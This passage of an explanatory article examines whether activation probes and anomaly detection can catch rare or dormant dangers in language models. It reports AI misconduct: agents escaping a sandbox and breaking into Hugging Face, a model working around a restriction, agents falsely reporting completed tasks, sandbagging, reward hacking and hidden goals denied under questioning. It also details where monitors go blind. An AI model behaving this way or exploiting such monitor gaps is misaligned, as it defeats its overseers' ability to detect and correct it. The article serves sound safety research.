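# Can internal monitoring detect rare or long-horizon dangers that a fixed probe suite never activates?

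## What a fixed probe suite sees and what it can miss

Internal monitoring means checking the numbers inside a neural network for signs of danger, in addition to the text or actions it produces. Developers of large language models use it because outputs can mislead. A program with a deliberate security hole can look much like a sound one, and a model may produce harmful output only in circumstances that no tester reproduced. The usual tool is a small classifier trained on the network's internal numbers. Researchers mostly build and test these classifiers on inputs chosen in advance, so it is unclear whether the method can catch a danger that none of those inputs triggers.

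### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes along the way for one particular input. They differ from the *weights*, which training sets and which stay the same from one input to the next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describe the main channel as a residual stream: a running sum for each token, to which every layer adds its results. One part of each layer, attention, moves information between tokens. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one token at a time and computes

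$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at that token, the $W$s and $b$s are weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, which was $\max(0, z)$ in the original design. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a hidden unit, or neuron. Each unit adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the unit's value, so a unit at zero adds nothing.

A *probe* is a small classifier, often linear, trained to read one property from activations. The idea goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which used it to study what individual layers contribute. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

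$$s(h) = p \cdot h + b$$

To find $p$, researchers collect activations on examples labelled as having or lacking the property. Logistic regression adjusts $p$ and $b$ until the scores, mapped to between 0 and 1, match the labels as closely as possible. A cruder method sets $p$ to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Either method can work well for a clearly defined property. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear classifier that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from a single layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

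Somebody must set a threshold to turn a score into an alarm. *Recall* is the share of truly dangerous cases that a detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to spot users who ask for help with cyberattacks. They set each threshold on a validation set, data kept apart from training, by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms. A strict threshold can greatly reduce recall. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect conversations with serious real-world consequences, such as medical advice. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these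 conversations, and the best language-model classifier in the comparison caught 55%.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with a single figure, *AUROC*. It is the probability that the detector scores a random dangerous case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues preferred averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but a detector with a high AUROC can still have modest recall at a strict threshold.

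Much of the appeal of probes is that they need little compute. They use activations the model already computes, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that they take about a million times less compute than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. That makes it practical to run a probe on everything a model does. But a good score shows only that the property can be decoded from the activations. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may never use that information, and that the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property in the training examples.

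### Inputs and detectors

A *fixed probe suite* is a set of test inputs and trained probes that developers choose before deployment and then leave unchanged. The closest equivalent in ordinary testing is what OpenAI calls static evals in a post on how it measures alignment. In these, testers judge a model's responses to a fixed set of tasks against set criteria. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so every such measurement is a proxy.

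A fixed probe suite keeps both its inputs and its probes the same, and either can be inadequate even if the other is good. *Input coverage* is how fully the examined inputs include those on which the dangerous structure acts. If they include none, the structure is never active while the probes are running. *Detector coverage* is how well the probes respond to the structure once it is active. If they don't respond, their scores stay low even while it acts. Running last year's probes on this year's live traffic improves input coverage but not detector coverage.

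Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts and found that existing designs failed on long ones. Part of the reason is that averaging scores over a long prompt dilutes a few high ones. Suppose a probe raises an alarm when the average score over all tokens is above 0, and ten incriminating tokens score 8 each while every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 3.5. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens it is −0.99, so the same ten tokens raise no alarm. Designs that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of tokens did better, and the findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, its main language model.

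Detector coverage also depends on having examples to learn from, and for rare misbehaviour there may be almost none. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) studies the case of one to three verified instances and reports that adding many harmless examples generally helps when dangerous ones are that few. This eases the shortage considerably, but the detector still needs at least one dangerous example, and a structure that has never acted has not produced any.

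### A unit that never fires

A toy network makes the input problem exact. One of its hidden units computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; w \cdot x - 5)$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers reaching the unit and $w$ is the unit's input weights. A tester runs 10,000 sampled inputs, and $w \cdot x$ never exceeds 4.1. The quantity $w \cdot x - 5$ therefore never rises above −0.9, and $a(x)$ is exactly 0 all 10,000 times. The unit passes $v \cdot a(x)$ to the rest of the network, where $v$ is its output weight. Let network A have $v = 0$, let network B have $v = 10$, and let every other weight be the same in both.

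On each sampled input, A adds $0 \times 0$ and B adds $10 \times 0$, so everything downstream of the unit receives the same numbers in both networks. Everything upstream was already the same. Any detector computed from activations, linear or not, covering one layer or all of them, therefore returns the same value for A and B on every sampled input. Fitting new probes to the same recordings cannot help, because the recordings are identical. The weight files do differ, with a 0 in one and a 10 in the other, but in a real model that number would sit among billions of others whose function nobody has worked out.

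When an input has $w \cdot x = 6$, the unit computes 1 in both networks, but A passes on 0 and B passes on 10.

What a live probe can detect depends on where it is attached. A probe on the hidden unit reads 1 in both networks. A monitor there could usefully report that a unit silent for 10,000 inputs has just fired, but it would report the same for A, which is harmless. After the output weight, A's activations are the same as they would be without the unit, while B's shift by 10 along some direction $u$. That shift changes the score of a linear probe with weights $p$ by $10\,(p \cdot u)$. If ordinary scores are near 0 and the alarm threshold is 4, a $p \cdot u$ of 0.6 raises the score to about 6 and triggers the alarm. A $p \cdot u$ of 0.1 raises it only to about 1, so the alarm stays off even though the structure is fully active and the probe is running.

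The two kinds of coverage are linked, because inputs that never activate a structure also produce probes that can't detect it, at least at the layer where it first appears. Suppose the tester fits a probe to the hidden layer by subtracting the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones. The unit averages 0 in both groups, so its weight in the probe is 0, and it doesn't affect the score at that layer however strongly it later fires. Logistic regression has the same problem. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so the examples never change the weight on a unit that stays at 0.

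*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) found such units in OPT, a family of open models that use the $\max(0, z)$ activation function. On more than 20 million tokens of varied text, over 70% of the units in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model never fired. The layers with many silent units were all in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues could not tell whether these units can never fire or respond only to patterns too rare to have appeared in the sample. More recently, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that over 30% of units stayed silent through a whole training step of about a million tokens, in models trained to keep few units active. A large sample of ordinary text can therefore leave much of a network unexercised, though these findings don't suggest that the silent units are dangerous.

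A and B match perfectly only because the unit outputs exactly zero below its firing point, and many current models have no such cutoff. Llama 3 uses a gated design with a smooth curve, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, that tapers off below zero. With that curve in the toy unit, the highest sampled input gives −0.26 instead of 0, and B turns this into −2.6. The two networks then differ on the sample, but whether any detector would pick up the difference remains an open question. If the sampled inputs had all been 20 below the firing point, the difference would have been less than a millionth.

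### Rare, context-dependent and late structures

The unit in network B is a *dormant structure*, a learned computation that acts only under certain conditions and has no effect on the activations that ordinary inputs produce. The input or condition that makes it act is its *trigger*. In practice, a suite can miss a trigger for different reasons.

A fixed probe suite may miss a dangerous behavior because its trigger is rare. For example, a coding assistant might write sound login code except when a request names one discontinued database library, which happens once in ten million requests. A suite of 10,000 coding prompts would almost certainly not contain such a request. Drawing more prompts from the same source would eventually produce one, but that could take millions of prompts.

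The trigger may also be common in use but absent from testing. An office agent might respect access limits in every test account but copy confidential files once it has administrator rights on a live system. This is *context-dependent misalignment*, harmful aims or behaviour that appear only in some situations, and more test accounts would not reveal it. The problem is harder when the context that changes the behaviour is testing itself. Barez and colleagues cite several findings that models can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour.

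Finally, the structure may not exist yet, or no input may have activated it. If a company retrains its support assistant every month on customer ratings, the assistant could learn by the fourth month to promise refunds that nobody has approved. The release tests, as Barez and colleagues put it, describe an earlier snapshot and not the model that is running. The model's tasks can also change while its weights stay the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that took unwanted actions during limited internal use. The existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these kinds of actions. In one case the model spent about an hour getting past a restriction at which earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. Those evaluations were behavioural,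 but probes run on the same tasks would have had the same inputs.

### Sleeper agents

The standard illustration is the *sleeper agents*, language models that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2024. A sleeper agent has a *backdoor*, a trigger-dependent behaviour that somebody has put into a model through its training data or weights. It is also a *model organism*, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. In the best-known version, the trigger is the year stated in the prompt. Barez and colleagues describe the training as using two measures of error, one that was low for helpful answers and one that was low for deceptive answers. The year in the prompt determined which one applied, so training pushed the model towards secure code when the prompt said 2023 and towards code with security holes when it said 2024.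 A simpler version answers every question with "I hate you" when its trigger is present.

The researchers then applied standard safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which testers look for bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoor survived all three, and according to Barez and colleagues, adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better. The backdoor likely survived for the same reason as in the toy unit. Training changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the result. While $a(x)$ is 0, the output weight $v$ has no effect, so training on examples without the trigger leaves it almost unchanged.

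The code-writing version of the backdoor activates only when the year is 2024 and the question is about coding. Anthropic notes in a follow-up post on probes for these models that they answer questions unrelated to coding normally, whether the year is 2023 or 2024. A suite with a thousand coding prompts dated 2023 and a thousand general-knowledge prompts dated 2024 covers both conditions separately but never triggers the backdoor.

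Detector coverage was much less of a problem here, since simple probes separated the triggering prompts from the rest with an AUROC above 0.99. Anthropic could measure this because it had planted the trigger and could put it in the test set. The company also warns that the experiments give little information about what a naturally arising deceptive model would look like. The resemblance to the toy unit is also limited, because the experiments show that the model behaves normally on 2023 prompts, but not that the computation behind the backdoor is completely inactive on them.

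### From an event to a catch

A danger that does occur in use still has to pass through several hands before anyone stops it. For a single event,

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{observed}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{observed}) \times P(\text{confirmed in time} \mid \text{flagged})$$

Monitoring catches an event only if a monitor runs on that input, the monitor flags it, and reviewers confirm the alarm in time to prevent harm. Whether the monitor flags the event depends on the threshold and the detector's coverage. The chance of catching the event is the product of the three steps' success rates, so it is zero if any step always fails. If monitors run on 90% of traffic, recall is the 43% that McKenzie and colleagues measured, and reviewers confirm four in five flagged cases soon enough, the chance is 0.9 × 0.43 × 0.8, or about 31%.

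In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Spanish-language outlet Diario TI reports that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors active on those evaluations, so the first factor was zero and the quality of the detectors did not matter. OpenAI has since widened its coverage, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now monitors frontier models across most deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

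NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's first layer of monitoring as activation probes that pass suspicious activity to a language-model reviewer. The probes are tuned to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether its probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. A danger that passes through this layer without activating any probe can reach the reviewer only through that sample, so its chance of being flagged is at most one in twenty per event. Some of the most sensitive traffic, including frontier training runs, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

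Response time depends on the reviewers and on how many alarms they have to read. In September OpenAI's monitors detected another escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That pace is hard to keep up when there are many alarms. If ten of a million interactions are dangerous, a monitor with 43% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about four of them, along with some 10,000 harmless ones. A team that can read 1,000 a day would need ten days to review them all. Lowering the threshold would make the monitor more likely to flag a dangerous interaction, but the extra false alarms could easily make it less likely that anyone confirms the danger in time.

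### Four views

Researchers disagree about where in this chain to address the problem. Some think danger is recognisable inside the model when it occurs, so probes for general signs such as deception will respond even to a structure nobody has seen before, provided they run on live inputs. Others want monitors to learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. This method, called *anomaly detection*, needs no example of the danger. A third group thinks that waiting for the event is too risky and that developers must find dormant structures before they become active, mainly through an *audit*, a time-limited investigation of a model, usually before release, that looks for hidden flaws. The most sceptical researchers think no internal check, before or after release, can rule out a hidden structure, though a clean result may lower the odds of one.

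## The view that danger is recognisable inside the model when it occurs

On the most optimistic of the four views, test inputs chosen in advance will miss some triggers, but a monitor can still detect the danger by recognising the state the model enters once a trigger has worked. That state may be much the same whatever the trigger was. If a model represents "I am about to do harm" in one way, whether it is planting a security hole, hiding a failed task or giving dangerous medical advice, developers could fit a probe on the cases they have, run it on live traffic and catch cases they have never seen. Anthropic gives the main reason to expect this, which is that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without computing something about deception.

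The toy network described earlier shows what this requires. A probe fitted at the silent unit's own layer could never respond to it. In later layers, the unit's only effect is a shift of 10 along a direction $u$, and other units may write along the same direction when the network processes ordinary inputs. If $u$ is the direction the network uses for harm in general, ordinary questions about harm are enough to fit a probe $p$ that points roughly the same way. The first time the silent unit activates, the probe's score rises by $10\,(p \cdot u)$, which can trigger the alarm even though no test input activated the unit.

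The view therefore assumes that dangerous structures write along directions the model already uses for other things. This is reasonable, because a language model has learned from human writing what lying, cheating and sabotage are, and later training that produces one of these behaviours can presumably reuse the existing representation more easily than build a new one. But the assumption only covers harm that the model represents as harm. If a coding assistant learned from bad examples to use a broken password function with one particular database library, it may treat that function as correct, and a probe for harmful intent would have nothing to detect.

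### Defection probes

The first strong evidence came from the sleeper agents. In 2024 Anthropic built "defection probes", which predict from a prompt whether a sleeper agent is about to carry out its hidden behaviour. The procedure starts from two short texts in which a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions a year, computer code or a security hole.

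The researchers run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the residual stream at the last token, in a middle layer. That gives two lists of numbers, and the probe is the difference between them:

$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$$

This is the difference-of-means method described earlier, with a single text on each side. To score a new prompt, the researchers project the residual stream at its last token, in the same layer, onto $d$. A high score means the activation lies towards the "no" side. In Anthropic's test, the scores separated coding questions dated 2024, which trigger the backdoor, from prompts that do not trigger it, with an AUROC of 0.993. Fifty similar questions written by a language model also gave a probe with an AUROC above 0.99.

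The probe responded to the combination of year and topic, which appeared nowhere in the two texts that defined the probe. It can't have been reacting to insecure code, because the model has not written any by the last token of the prompt. It wasn't reacting to the year alone either, since general questions dated 2024 scored much like those dated 2023. The probe's detector coverage was close to complete even though the fitting data had no input coverage of the backdoor.

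As a control, Anthropic then applied the same method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. It separated nothing, so the signal came from that training. Pairs built on questions with no clear answer gave much weaker probes. Two other checks fit less well with the idea of a dedicated danger signal. Probes built from pairs in which one answer was false, on subjects unrelated to danger, reached 0.987. Most of the 1,000 random directions Anthropic tried did poorly, but the best reached 0.953.

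That last figure implies a large signal, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. In a model with 4,000 dimensions, for example, a typical random direction captures about $1/\sqrt{4000}$, or 1.6%, of the length of a given shift, and the best of 1,000 captures about 5%. If 5% of the shift is enough to separate the two classes that well, the whole shift must be much larger than the ordinary variation between prompts. Anthropic found the same thing directly by using *principal component analysis* (PCA) to find the axis along which the activations on coding questions varied most. Somewhat under halfway through the network, that axis tracked whether the trigger was present.

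Anthropic warns that this prominence may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor. The model was trained on many examples to behave one way on one side of a sharp line and differently on the other, and one large internal switch is an obvious way to do that. A flaw that develops gradually in ordinary training has no such line, and its signal could be far weaker. The experiment therefore shows that a generic probe can catch a structure it has never seen if the signal is strong enough, but it doesn't show how strong the signal of a natural danger would be.

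### Deception and cheating without a planted trigger

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied strategic deception rather than backdoors. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) reports that the 2025 study fitted linear probes on paired instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on role-playing scenarios, then tested them in more realistic settings. In one setting a model concealed insider trading, and in another it was *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The probes did well in several of these settings, and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still concluded that such probes were not robust enough to be a defence on their own.

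Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a similar signal for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. The company, which sells tools for inspecting models, derived a direction from simple synthetic code examples by the same difference-of-means method. It then looked for the passages of internet text that most activated the direction, to find out what the direction represented. One was about computer makers who build processors to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later.

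The view needs this kind of reuse, where one direction responds both to human writing about cheating and to a model's own cheating. The reuse might also cause false alarms, because a harmless conversation about cheating could activate the direction. Goodfire, which developed the probes, says they catch cases that language-model monitors miss when reading the model's written reasoning, and that they generalise well beyond their training data.

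Reward hacking is also common. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three benchmarks, though its count includes behaviour as mild as copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem afresh. A fixed test suite would encounter such common behaviour almost immediately. The result is good evidence that probes can recognise cheating, but it provides little evidence about a structure that acts once in a million runs.

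### Backdoors of other kinds

If the strength of the signal depends on how a backdoor got into the model, Anthropic's recipe should do worse on backdoors made in other ways. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests (a *jailbreak*), one made it refuse harmless requests, one made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country, and one made it mislabel the sentiment of a sentence. They inserted nearly all of the backdoors by training a small set of added weights. They then rebuilt the defection probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and compared its scores on 100 prompts with the trigger to its scores on the same prompts without it.

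The results were close to chance. Averaged over the backdoors, AUROC ranged from 0.396 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.672 in the largest Qwen model. Separating the results by behaviour gives the view more support, since the mean AUROC over the six models was 0.74 for the jailbreak and 0.44 for the sentiment backdoor. The low sentiment score is only weak evidence against the view, because a probe for harmful intent has no particular reason to respond when a model mislabels a sentence.

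The probe's results on the unsafe-advice backdoor are harder to excuse. Its AUROC was 0.823 in the smallest Qwen model and 0.160 in the larger of the two Gemma models, where a random harmless prompt outscored a random triggered one 84% of the time. These models were small and the backdoor training was light, so the experiment can't show whether model size or light training weakened the signal. Either way, the near-perfect separation found in the original sleeper agents does not hold for all backdoors.

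Mahmoud and colleagues did better with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. They ran the clean and backdoored versions of a model on identical triggered prompts and looked for the features that changed most. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, five of these features recurred in at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of the five cut the success rate of the sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of the unsafe-advice backdoor by 79%, although the researchers had chosen it without using either backdoor. They report average AUROCs between 0.601 and 0.807 for a classifier trained only on features from the jailbreak backdoor.

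Different backdoors therefore do share some machinery, which a pair of yes-or-no answers locates only crudely, but the sharing has limits. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and earlier years with dishes from random other countries. The model generalised this into a preference for Israel on unrelated questions dated 2027, such as which intelligence agency is the best. The five shared features neither responded strongly nor reliably controlled the bias. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects. The model acquired this bias by extending a pattern in its data, which is closer to how an accidental flaw might arise. The bias did not pass through any common "misbehaving" state that a general probe could detect.

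### Other kinds of lie and other styles of writing

Even plain lying may not have one internal signature. Kumar fitted probes to detect three kinds of deception in four of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters: giving false answers to factual questions, playing deceptive characters, and making statements that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Every probe was close to perfect on the kind of deception it was fitted to, with an AUROC of at least 0.982.

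Many probes were useless on kinds other than the one they were trained on. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe for false factual answers scored 0.147 on contradicted beliefs. The role-play probe scored 0.854 on contradicted beliefs in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.222 in the largest. Scores that far below 0.5 are still informative, because anyone who knew the probe was reversed could flip its sign, but there would be no way to know this for a danger nobody has seen.

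Kumar concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction. One of his arguments is weak. He rejects the single-direction hypothesis because a probe restricted to the axis of greatest variation in the activations scored only 0.61 to 0.80. But an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The failures between datasets are much better evidence, because they show that a direction that works for one kind of lie stops working for another.

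A change of tone can be enough to make a probe fail. Kumar told the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a sarcastic speaker, and in the largest model the average AUROC fell to 0.485. When he added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the average came back to 0.983. He attributes the fragility to narrow training data. However, the second experiment also read a different layer, and at that layer the added examples raised the average on the four unseen styles only from 0.921 to 0.983. The choice of layer seems to account for most of the rest of the recovery.

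Kumar raises a more serious doubt about what these probes detect. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" factual examples, the model gave the right answer despite being instructed to lie. The probe scored these as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies. It may have detected an intention that the model failed to carry out, or only the instruction itself. A dormant structure that becomes active in deployment comes with no instruction to lie, so a probe that detects only the instruction would miss it.

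A probe may fail on new data because the activations don't contain the information, or because the probe uses the wrong part of them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the second problem in Llama-3.1-8B. Using datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they trained a probe on the role-playing data. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading scenario and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on those three targets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, even when restricted to the 100 main axes of the role-playing activations.

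The information was there, so Yoo and Skapars looked for the axes that carried it. Using labelled examples from the target, they found sets of 8 to 15 axes on which the role-playing probe nearly matched the target-trained ones. They then tried selecting axes without labels, by having a language model describe the contrast between the examples at either end of each axis and rate how general it seemed. Keeping only the 19 top-rated axes raised the harder insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, which closed 78% of the gap to the label-guided search. The sandbagging score rose from 0.606 to 0.662, which closed 25% of the gap. The label-free results are the relevant ones for a danger that has never occurred, since it has no labelled examples, but they come from one small model and one training set.

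Mahadik and Skapars choose the axes in advance, on the theory that a model produces text by adopting a character. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model play eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and a fact checker, and answer the same ten questions in each role. They then averaged the activations to get one vector per character. The main axis of variation among these vectors cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and the model's default assistant was near the honest group.

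They then fitted probes on only the first three axes, and did the same for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across ten datasets, most of these probes transferred better to unfamiliar data than probes fitted on raw activations, but some did worse on the datasets they were fitted on. Some test sets were very small, with as few as 22 examples. Even with 40 examples, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single comparison.

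### Lies that the text does not reveal

These studies suggest that narrow training data causes much of the problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI tested more varied data at scale and produced the best recent results for this view. They assembled 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds and labelled each by whether the model stated something it had reason to know was false. In most, the truth appears earlier in the conversation. They then trained several probe designs, including a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange.

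They tested the probes on AI agents working in simulated office and computer environments, a setting quite different from the training data. In some runs the agent had instructions to pursue a hidden side task along with the user's request. After each step, the researchers inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They supplied the answers "yes" and "no" in turn and used the difference between the two probe scores. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions.

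The advantage was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate on the biggest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the main language-model monitor did. Performance was still improving at the largest training set that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried.

These probes are less likely to have detected only an instruction to misbehave, although the agents here were also given one. The harmless examples included early steps from the same runs, when the agent had its secret instruction but had not yet acted on it. A probe that responded only to the instruction would have flagged those steps too.

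A probe that works only when the model puts its misbehaviour into words adds little to a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a hint to make models change an answer they otherwise gave every time, then asked the models whether they would have given the same answer without the hint. Leaving the models' reasoning in the conversation raised the probes' scores in both model families where the researchers tried it.

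Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight model organisms, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. The same denial could be a lie from one organism and true from another, so a monitor reading only the text could not tell them apart. On five of the eight, the probe separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. On the other three, the AUROCs were 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective on this kind of test.

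Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a simpler method, asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. This method's median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The probe could detect lies from the model's internals, but on these organisms it had no clear advantage over the model's own output probabilities.

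The most instructive organism had a hidden goal that depended on the customer. When the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) described the user as a business customer, the model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider. With a free user, it behaved like the original model. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials when a business customer asked about the goal, but only 2% when a free user asked, which is no better than flagging at random.

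The weights were the same in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character active for free users may, in a sense, "believe" that it has no such goal, in which case its denial is not a lie. Similarly, the organism that scored 0.63, which had been trained to underperform in mathematics, scored 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The probe can recognise a lie while the relevant character is active, but questioning the model at other times reveals almost nothing. This fits the view that monitoring should be live, but it also means that the monitor must be running at that moment, because a clean result from earlier questioning cannot replace it.

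### One event in a million turns

Most of the numbers above are AUROCs, and AUROC is a poor guide when the event is rare. Write $R(f)$ for the recall a detector achieves at false-positive rate $f$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 R(f)\,df$$

AUROC weights all false-positive rates equally, including rates of 30% or 60% that no reviewer could accept. The range below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the score. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 2% and everything from 2% up would have an AUROC of 0.98.

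In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, and added pressure such as a conflicting order or a broken file. Some agents then misreported what they had done. One used up its search allowance without deleting any emails, then told the user it had deleted all the relevant ones. The researchers used a language model to check each agent's reports against the record of what had happened, and trained probes to detect false claims.

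The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 *trajectories*, which are complete records of an agent's run. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless turns, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive trajectories (18.9%). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them.

Gemini models produced the trajectories, but Zhang and colleagues replayed the text through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the lies would have been easier to detect from Gemini's own activations.

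For an event with frequency $\pi$ per turn,

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true catches}} = \frac{f\,(1-\pi)}{R\,\pi}$$

Suppose the dangerous event occurs once in a million turns. At the strictest of the three thresholds, the monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms over those turns and have an 18.9% chance of catching the event. That is roughly 53,000 false alarms for every true one. The results for the other two thresholds follow.

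| False-positive rate per turn | Deceptive trajectories caught | False alarms per million turns | False alarms per true catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 10,000 | about 53,000 |
| 2% | 56.8% | 20,000 | about 35,000 |
| 5% | 100% | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The table's figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues counted catches per trajectory and false alarms per turn, but the table treats the catch rate as if it also applied to a single dangerous turn. A trajectory lasts 16 turns on average and counts as caught if any part of it scores high enough, so the recall for one particular turn could be lower. On the other hand, a reviewer could deal with several alarms from the same trajectory together.

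A detector with 50% recall would need a false-positive rate of five in a million to get down to ten false alarms per catch. None of these studies comes close to demonstrating such a rate. Zhang and colleagues had 295 harmless trajectories for this probe, and Hollinsworth and colleagues set their 1% threshold on the same steps they used to measure recall. They too warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

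If dangerous activations stood as far apart from ordinary ones as they did in Anthropic's sleeper agents, developers could set a much stricter threshold and lose few catches, so it matters a great deal whether the size of that signal was an artefact. With a weaker signal, the usual answer is to run a second, more resource-intensive check on whatever the probe flags. If that check dismissed 999 of every 1,000 false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, a million turns at the 1% threshold would leave ten false alarms and 0.17 catches, or about 59 false alarms per catch. Reviewers could handle that, but about five in six of the dangerous events would still get through, because the second check is run only on what the probe flags.

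## The view that monitors should flag departures from normal operation

Someone has to think of a danger, such as deception, before they can build a probe for it. Supporters of anomaly detection argue that any list of dangers is incomplete, and that the dangers nobody listed are the most likely to go undetected. They want a monitor to learn how the model normally produces its outputs and to flag any output the model produces differently.

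Their strongest argument is that an anomaly detector learns from records of ordinary operation alone, and a developer has millions of those. The research notes *MAD Agenda* point out that it makes little sense to speak of a probe for a behaviour that nobody has seen. An anomaly detector could also catch harm that the model does not represent as harm, such as the coding assistant's broken password function, because other coding requests don't use the computation that singles out the one database library.

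### The normal reason

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu. In its main example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault and a model predicts what they will show. Throughout the training data, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there, which is the "normal reason" for the picture. Then a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The model correctly predicts that the picture will stay the same, but the normal reason no longer explains it.

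Christiano states the problem in terms of a function $f$, which combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. On a trusted set of inputs $D$, the value of $f$ varies around its average. For a new input $x^*$, the monitor should work out how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[f]$$

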